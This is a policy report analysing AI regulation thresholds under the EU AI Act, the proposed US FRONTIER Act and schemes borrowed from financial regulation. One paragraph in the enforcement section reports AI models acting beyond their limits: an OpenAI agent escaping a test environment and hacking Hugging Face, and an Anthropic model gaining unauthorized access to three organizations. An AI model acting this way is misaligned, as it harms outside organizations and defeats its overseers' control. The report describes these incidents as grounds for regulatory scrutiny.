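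### Notice, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before a large training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the notice is due within two weeks of the estimate, which may be months before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute during training and after release, in case the total later exceeds it.

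In a short notice, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it reached that number.

With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official text of the procedure, requires the provider to substantiate that argument. According to the guidelines, the provider might persuade the Commission with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, together with details of the model's design and training data. The provider can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission still places a dangerous model with good safeguards in the upper tier. The case becomes harder to make the further the model exceeds the threshold.

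The provider must meet the upper tier's duties while the Commission considers the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If it accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change, and the Commission may later move the model back into the upper tier.

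The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the required level of ability rises as the field advances. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have been close to the frontier in 2023. By late 2026, its provider could point to models trained with ten times as much compute and plausibly argue that its own is no longer among the most advanced.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute among the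 criteria. The Commission has also said, in answers to common questions, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A small model that can browse the web, write code and run it for hours might therefore qualify.

The provider must meet the heavier duties from the day the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations and the provider did not report this. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission may fine the provider for failing to notify it.

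### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

The Act states the upper tier's duties in general terms. For instance, it requires a provider to assess systemic risk but does not list the tests to use. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

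The Code's safety and security chapter applies to providers in the upper tier, who file two documents with the AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list both among the expected submissions. The Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company and resembles the frameworks that California requires. The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model, and the provider has to write it before placing that model on the market.

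In the Model Report, a provider describes the model, the systemic risks it identified, the tests it ran and the safeguards it adopted. It must also justify releasing the model by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. California requires no such justification, so a developer could tell California that its model gave some help with a cyberattack without defending the release.

The AI Office does not license models, so a provider that has done this work can release its model without waiting for approval. A weak justification does not block the release, but officials can use it as the starting point for an investigation. The Act requires risk assessment throughout a model's life, so the provider must also update the report as it improves the model or learns of new risks.

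Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from the Act. A provider that hasn't signed must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one. The Commission has told such providers to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, it will mainly check whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. These incentives are modest, and a company with good lawyers might prefer answering more requests to making detailed commitments.

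### Which operations count

Under the guidelines, a provider generally counts all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. That includes the main training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. A provider that builds on an existing model's parameters also counts the compute used to produce them.

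Later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company can't reset its training compute total by giving an improved version a new name.

Several kinds of compute stay out of the total:

- testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- experiments that only taught the staff something
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
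- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes some exclusions of this kind as open to gaming.

For a common type of language model, a provider can estimate the number of operations in the main training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Suppose a developer called Elm plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The main run will take 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13, or 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Elm will use another 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, most of which it will discard, and 1.2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so Elm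 must notify the Commission, even though the main run alone is below the threshold.

If Elm published the synthetic data, it could leave out the compute that produced it. The total would fall to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would disappear, even though the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text from other text on the internet, but that reason hardly applies to a developer that made the data itself.

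A provider can instead estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours at half of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The Commission accepts a compute estimate that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25. For models reported just below the 10^25 threshold, the estimate isn't precise enough to establish whether they are actually below it.

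### Companies that modify another company's model

Thousands of businesses fine-tune models they did not build, and most do not become providers of the modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change counts as significant if it took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

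Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose parameters anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25. The table applies the rule to this model and to a hypothetical model just below the upper threshold.

| Original model | Modification | One third of the original | Result for the company that modifies it |
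|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | Provider in the upper tier |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Provider in the upper tier, since the total is 1.3 × 10^25 |

In the top row, a company could use more compute to modify Llama than the Act's upper threshold for a whole model and still have no duties as a provider. The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for companies that modify large models.

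The third row shows a gap between the two rules. The modified model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations in all, but the original developer stopped at 9 × 10^24 and the second company added less than a third of that. On a plain reading, neither company has the upper tier's duties. The original developer can't create this situation by hiring a contractor, because training done on its behalf counts as its own. Two independent companies could create it by accident, and the Commission would then have to designate the model or argue that the second company had changed it significantly.

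A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For a model as large as Llama 3 405B, this limit would be almost three quarters lower than one based on the model's actual compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the one-third test today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

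A company that becomes a provider in the lower tier must document only its own changes and the data it added. In the upper tier, it must notify the Commission, assess systemic risk and reduce it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum fine is €150 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

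*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers the European Commission's "first tool of choice" and says the Commission might use its formal powers where those discussions are not enough. The Commission began using those powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined the informal discussions.

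It is less clear that the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a false answer. If the same applies to models, the Commission would need to take a more formal step to compel an answer.

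By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 describes the replies as concerning safety and security, so it may have combined the two sets. Either way, the requests suggest that the Commission is prepared to apply a market-access trigger to developers headquartered outside Europe.

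The Act's hardest test so far involves models that had not been released to customers when the incidents occurred. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office questioned both companies after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The companies can argue that it does not, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission holds that a model's life begins with its main training run, and that risk assessment must cover the model's whole life.

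The Commission gets most of its evidence from companies, but it is looking for other sources. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. It has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets businesses report a provider whose model they use. These measures are more likely to reveal that a model is dangerous than that a provider gave a false compute figure. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research service, treats verifying training runs, both declared and undeclared, as a problem that still needs work.

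### How far officials can soften the notch

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, unlike officials in California. The European Commission's official text of *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires the Commission to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Those amendments postponed other parts of the Act but left the threshold unchanged.

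Raising the threshold would move the notch but not shrink it. The lower tier does shrink it, because a provider that crosses 10^25 already has technical documentation and a copyright policy. Digital Magazin nevertheless describes the step as a change of regime, and the new work does differ in kind, because a provider above the threshold must look for dangers and deal with them as well as describe its model.

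If the Commission judged every model only by its capabilities, the notch at the threshold would disappear. Two equally capable models, one trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and the other with 1.01 × 10^25, would have the same duties, and a developer would have no reason to hold back compute. Rebuttal and designation bring the Act closer to that result, but it still treats the two sides of the threshold differently. A provider above the threshold has to notify the Commission, prove that its model belongs in the lower tier, and meet the heavier duties during the rebuttal. Below the threshold, the Commission has to find the model and make the case for the upper tier, and the heavier duties begin only after designation.

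In the invented example of a notch, the documents cost $5 million and each extra 10 percent of compute earned $3 million, so a developer did better to stay below the threshold unless it could exceed it by about 17 percent. If a developer above the threshold has an even chance of winning a rebuttal, but must spend $3 million of the $5 million before it learns the outcome, its expected cost falls to $4 million. If a model just below the threshold has a 30 percent chance of designation, staying there has an expected cost of $1.5 million. Crossing then costs $2.5 million more than staying below, and a developer gains by crossing if it can exceed the threshold by a little over 8 percent.

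On those assumptions, the two powers halve the range in which a developer gains by holding back. The result depends entirely on the odds, though, which developers have little basis for estimating. If they believe the Commission will rarely designate a model, the powers achieve much less. Early notice helps somewhat, because a provider that sends its forecasts before training may get an answer before it has paid for most of the work.

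Designation looks more useful than rebuttal because it targets developers that stay below the threshold with a highly capable model, which is where a compute threshold fails worst. Rebuttal mostly spares developers of unremarkable models some paperwork. As the frontier advances, the Commission could face many rebuttal requests, when it would do better to raise the threshold for everyone. Both powers make the rules less predictable, because a developer can calculate its training compute in advance but can't know how officials will compare its model with others that may not exist yet.

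The EU's upper threshold matters most to companies planning a model of about 10^25 operations, particularly those that release their models openly, because they could realistically choose to stay below it. The largest developers, such as OpenAI or Google, would have to give up around nine tenths of the compute in a model of 10^26 operations to do the same, and no saving on documentation could justify that.

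## The FRONTIER Act in the United States Congress

No federal law in the United States requires developers to publish anything before they release a frontier model. The most developed proposal for such a law is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill keeps California's compute threshold but replaces its single revenue threshold with tests that combine revenue and spending on AI. It would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on the same subjects, so a developer that avoided the federal duties might have no state duties either.

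### Three cumulative tiers

As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
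| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Published framework, annual independent audit, registration, confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

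The transparency report is due before or at deployment, which the bill defines almost exactly as California does, and it covers the same basic facts as California's report. Every frontier developer must also include its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but only for assessments made under its frontier AI framework, and developers in the lowest tier don't need one. Alder, the invented start-up, could therefore probably leave out its finding that its model helps people grow a dangerous pathogen, as it could in California. Alder also has a reason not to write a framework voluntarily, because it would then have more to disclose.

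The bill gives the lowest tier a reason to publish on time. Any frontier developer that breaks the disclosure rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. California's law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers and doesn't specify how to count violations when a report is late.

In the second tier, a new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which SB 53 lacks. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer would also have to register by filing a statement of its identity, offices, main owners and contacts. The statement would not have to include how much compute any model used. Developing or operating a frontier model without a current statement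 would be prohibited, with a penalty of $10,000 a day.

The third tier's verification organization has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, even if the developer follows them perfectly. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree about whether a model meets this standard, since they must put a value on both the good it will do and a disaster that has never happened.

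At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The public gets a redacted version of the report. The developer chooses its own verifier, which is an obvious weakness, though the Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke a verifier's license.

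A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, regardless of its developer's tier, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The bill therefore goes beyond disclosure, but it does not include government testing before release or a regulator modeled on those in finance.

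### What the money tests do well

Both money tests cover the 36 months before the first day of each month. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a developer could spend $600 million on AI in December and another $600 million in January without reaching it in either year, but the bill adds the two sums together. A developer also cannot leave the tier quickly. If it spent $1.2 billion evenly over 2027 and nothing afterward, it would remain above the spending threshold until early 2030.

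The low revenue threshold also brings in fast-growing companies much sooner than California's does. Dogwood, the invented company whose revenue grows by 15 percent a month, would not become a large frontier developer under California's law until January 2029. If it had grown at the same rate before 2027, its 36-month revenue would have passed $50 million in September 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, Dogwood would therefore enter the second tier as soon as it had spent $1 billion on AI.

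A long window is less helpful for the third tier. Dogwood's revenue over 36 months would not pass $5 billion until June 2029, when it would be earning almost $700 million a month, or more than $8 billion a year. A company with steady revenue would reach the same total on about $1.7 billion a year, so the fastest-growing companies would have several times the annual revenue of steady ones when the strictest duties began to apply. Congress could reduce this lag by adding an alternative test based on revenue in the most recent 12 months.

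The bill's spending test counts amounts "paid or incurred", however the company books them. A developer that buys $2 billion of chips would normally record them as an asset and spread the cost over several years, but under the test the whole purchase can count at once.

The bill still leaves room for judgment about which spending counts. It covers spending attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, but doesn't list the cost of serving customers. Developers often use the same chips for both, and the bill doesn't specify how to divide the cost. A developer near $1 billion could therefore assign more of a data center's cost to serving customers. Because the bill counts security and evaluation, a developer just above the threshold could also get below it by testing its models less. Few companies would do that to avoid an audit, but leaving those two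 items out would have little downside.

Combining affiliates' figures is meant to stop a company from putting its research in one subsidiary and its sales in another, but it doesn't cover independent partners. A laboratory could license its model cheaply to a separate distributor that collects most of the revenue, and the laboratory's own total might stay below $50 million.

The compute test counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, as in California. But the bill doesn't specify whether to count compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model that then teaches a smaller one. The European Commission has published answers to those questions. Counting compute isn't on the bill's list of regulations for the Under Secretary to write, so developers would probably make their own choices until a court or Congress intervened.

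### Gaps in the text

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to enter the second or third tier. For example, a hypothetical laboratory called Fir has trained a frontier model, spent $5 billion on AI in three years and had $40 million in revenue. Its spending is five times the threshold, but it stays in the lowest tier because its revenue is $10 million too low. Fir must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework, audit or registration.

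This is the bill's most serious weakness against avoidance, because a company funded by investment can hold down its revenue more easily than any other figure. Fir could postpone a product launch or offer a free trial and lose a few million dollars in sales, which is trivial compared with its research budget. An established company couldn't do this, because it depends on its revenue.

California treats an oil company with one frontier model as a large frontier developer because of its oil sales, while the FRONTIER Act would put it in the second tier only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. That is a reasonable argument for requiring both revenue and spending, but the spending test would have the same effect by itself. The revenue test mainly adds an exemption for rich laboratories with little to sell, and it's hard to see why a framework or an audit matters less for them. Using the spending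 test alone would bring Fir into the second tier without affecting small start-ups.

The bill's definition of an affiliate also appears to contain a drafting mistake. California's law treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other directly or indirectly, including through intermediaries. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", and its provisions on controlled entities and common control also refer to "such intermediary". Read literally, the definition excludes a company that directly owns a laboratory.

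Suppose a corporation with $60 billion in revenue directly owns a laboratory that has spent $2 billion and earned $40 million. Read literally, the definition does not count the parent's revenue, so the laboratory stays in the lowest tier. If the corporation owned the laboratory through a holding company, the laboratory would move up at least one tier. A court might well reject the literal reading, since the sponsors plainly meant to combine corporate groups. But a company facing penalties of $1 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue for it. Adding the words "directly or" before "through" would remove that argument.

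The definition that determines when an updated model needs a new report is also doubtful. The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Publishing the files of a model that customers could previously reach only online would count, and should, because the developer can no longer withdraw it. But a developer that retrained a model to be much better at cyberattacks, then offered it through the same service with the same features, could argue that it had changed the model but not the deployment. The Under Secretary must write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, and might fix this by treating a heavily retrained model as new.

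The Under Secretary would have much less freedom over the thresholds. The bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but not to lower them. Every two years, the Under Secretary must review whether an increase is warranted, considering inflation, cheaper computing and more efficient training methods. Inflation and cheaper computing are good reasons to raise the figures, because they bring smaller firms over a fixed threshold. More efficient training can be a reason to lower the compute figure, because it lets a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations began to pose catastrophic risks, the Under Secretary could not cover them without new legislation.

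The bill lets regulators raise the thresholds but not lower them, which seems to reflect distrust of regulators more than a need to give developers notice. Developers would benefit from knowing that the thresholds couldn't be tightened halfway through a project. However, the bill already delays any change for at least 180 days and applies it only to later obligations, which could also protect them from sudden reductions. The European Commission, by contrast, can place an individual model in the EU's upper tier even if the model is below the compute threshold.

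A developer can delay publishing a transparency report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons, but it must still send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of deployment. This would suit a model with strong hacking abilities that the developer wants to give to network defenders first. However, the bill does not limit the number of customers or the length of the delay, so the public could wait a long time for the report if a developer kept expanding a confidential release.

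### Companies or models

Obernolte's office published the sponsors' reasons for these tiers in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In that document, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying coverage to substantial research spending would limit the bill to a handful of companies and spare start-ups. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a similar argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed regulating large developers as companies and suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, with $1 billion as an illustrative figure.

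They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Newer models often improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and training compute doesn't include that work. A legislator who relies on training compute may have to keep revising the threshold as methods change. Spending is a broader measure, because a company has to pay for its researchers, experiments and chips whichever method it uses.

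Their other main point is that some dangers come from how a company operates. A thief may steal a model because the company has poor security, or employees may use an unreleased model recklessly. A report on one released model may not mention these failures, so it makes sense for a company-wide framework to have a company-wide trigger.

Entity-based triggers should also be harder to avoid for developers far above the spending threshold. A developer can often cut a training run by 10 percent and lose little, but one far above a spending threshold would have to shrink its whole research program to get below it. Dividing the same work among several smaller models would not help. A developer near the threshold may be able to get below it by reclassifying a few million dollars of spending.

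The main objection to entity-based triggers is that a company can build a dangerous model without spending much. DeepSeek's influence despite its modest size led Bommasani and colleagues to warn against relying on company size. Training methods improve and chips get cheaper, so a capability that only the richest laboratories can afford this year may be affordable for many others a few years later. Supporters of entity-based triggers can answer that the richest companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and that their disclosures will give everyone else some warning. That supports regulating those companies most closely, but it hardly justifies exempting the next company to release a model with the same capability, particularly one with weaker safeguards.

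Model-based triggers also have practical advantages, since developers can predict their training compute and cloud providers can help to check it. To check a private company's AI spending, officials need its accounts and a rule for dividing shared costs, and a foreign company's accounts may be difficult to get. A transparency report also has to describe a specific model, so a law with an entity-based trigger still needs a way to decide which of a company's models require a report.

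A model-based trigger therefore suits the transparency report, and an entity-based trigger suits the framework and audit. The FRONTIER Act follows this division only in part, because a company's spending counts only if it has a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $10 billion on AI and kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would have none of these duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted an entity-based trigger to cover risks that a compute threshold misses, but the bill's entity-based trigger can only remove duties from companies that the compute threshold already covers.

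Anthropic's outline for a federal law, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, handled a case like Fir's better. It would have required the largest developers to publish a framework for severe risks and a system card for each model, and it proposed penalties for false statements about compliance. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research or capital. Meeting either would be enough, so the law would cover Fir because of its spending. Anthropic's figures are higher than the bill's, since the bill allows three years to reach $1 billion, but requiring developers to meet only one threshold makes avoidance much harder. The outline's duties were weaker, relying mainly on companies' own statements that they were following their frameworks. Anthropic would have been subject to the rules it proposed,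 and it already published similar documents, so it would probably have spent less on compliance than some of its rivals.

Another House bill, H.R. 9917, would require some operators to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers a system if its training compute would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, and on their trend it would buy about twice as many in 2026. Falling prices would gradually exempt more powerful models from a fixed dollar threshold unless it were adjusted, and would bring poorer companies within reach of a fixed compute threshold.

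### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger proposal. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater national uniformity among their reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models. Its provisions on frontier models included transparency, incident reporting, verification organizations and whistleblower protection.

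Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the July bill was drawn from this draft. Separating the frontier provisions from the rest gave Congress a smaller bill to debate. The new bill has no whistleblower protections, although the audits and compute totals would be easier to trust if employees could safely report false ones. A separate package from Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, includes support for AI whistleblowers. California's ban on retaliation would probably survive the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because the bill would preempt state rules only on disclosures and reports by developers, and on outside checks on them.

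The sponsors also changed the bill's preemption provision, which would override some state laws. The June draft would have preempted state AI rules for three years. The July bill's preemption has no end date but covers fewer subjects. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets.

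The introduced text would preempt state law much more broadly than it would impose federal duties. Section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, with no minimum amount of compute. If a company's largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations in total, a state could not require the company to disclose that model's catastrophic risks, even though the federal bill would require nothing from it. Nor could a state require Fir to publish a framework. Staying below a federal threshold would benefit a developer more than staying below any state's threshold does today, because no state could set a lower one.

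The bill gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and very large developers a year after a verifier with capacity to take them on is licensed. Section 9 has no such delay, so it would apparently stop California from enforcing its own framework requirement on the day the president signed the bill, up to a year before the federal requirement began. Congress could avoid this gap by having preemption of each state duty start when the matching federal duty does.

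### Objections and the revised bill

Most criticism of the June draft concerned its preemption of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because its preemption was so sweeping. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

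One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. His own bill used the same 10^26 threshold as California and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The White House opposed the bill, which did not pass the Utah Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December 2026, Fiefia still objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July text, which would preempt the core of his bill with no time limit.

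Industry groups argue for a single rulebook. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. That argument is stronger against varied state rules on ordinary AI products than against the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which exempt most small businesses and closely resemble one another. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

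Trahan has since moved toward her critics' position. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated bill and, according to Targeted News Service, announced that the full text would follow. The summary replaces the bar on state obligations with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. As of November 29, she had not published the new text.

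A federal floor would make the compute threshold matter less, since a state could presumably require documents from developers below it. But someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises. The answer may differ by company. California requires less of a large developer than the FRONTIER Act does, but it would require a framework from the oil company that the federal bill leaves in its lowest tier. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down California's and free the oil company from that duty. Comparing them duty by duty and company by company would avoid this, but would sacrifice the uniformity that industry wants.

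The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by September, according to *US HB9925* (2026) on the legislative tracker LegiScan. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's six sponsors, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass in the current Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

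Whoever reintroduces the bill will face a different majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. Their plans for AI are still unclear. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure and has said he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling on state law. Section 9 as introduced therefore looks unlikely to pass the next House. The three tiers may well survive in some form, but it is unclear from the November announcement whether Fir would still be in the lowest one.

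## Proposals modelled on financial regulators

A company usually has to file documents and then wait before it can sell shares to the American public. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires the same of AI developers. Several proposals for AI borrow different parts of financial regulation, and some go beyond disclosure and would keep a model off the market if it failed a test.

### How a registration statement gets its force

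The Securities Act of 1933 bars companies from selling securities until a registration statement takes effect, by default 20 days after filing. Most companies agree to wait until the SEC's staff have no more questions, which gives those that need the money a strong incentive to answer. If a company sells without a required registration, buyers can sue to get their money back with interest. Large, established companies can avoid the wait by using a type of filing that takes effect immediately.

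SEC staff check only whether the statement is complete and clear, so a company that has never made a profit and may never make one can still sell its shares if it says so plainly. The SEC can block a statement that is obviously incomplete and suspend one that turns out to be misleading. It is illegal to tell buyers that the SEC has approved the shares.

The SEC can't verify most of what it reads, so the Act also relies on lawsuits. If the statement was false or misleading about something important, buyers can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, the banks that sold the shares and the accountants who certified the figures, all of whom have a defense if they made reasonable checks. People outside the company therefore have a strong reason to read the draft carefully.

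The table compares a registered share offering with five AI schemes.

| Scheme | Trigger | What the company provides | Reader | Wait before release | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered share offering | Public sale of securities | Registration statement | SEC and investors | Usually until SEC staff are satisfied | Lawsuits by buyers; SEC action |
| National model registry | Compute, data, model size or high-risk field | Registry entry | Government | None, but filing comes first | Fines; business customers may not use unregistered models |
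| AI disclosure to the SEC | Anything about AI that matters to investors | Annual section and incident reports | Investors | None | SEC enforcement |
| June 2026 executive order | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days, voluntary | None |
| Industry-funded standards body | Scores on the body's benchmarks | Access to the model | The body and federal agencies | Up to 30 days, voluntary at first | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market |
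| Mandatory vetting | Training volume and capability | Access for an independent evaluation | Federal evaluators or licensed verifiers | Until the model passes | No release |

### Registering models

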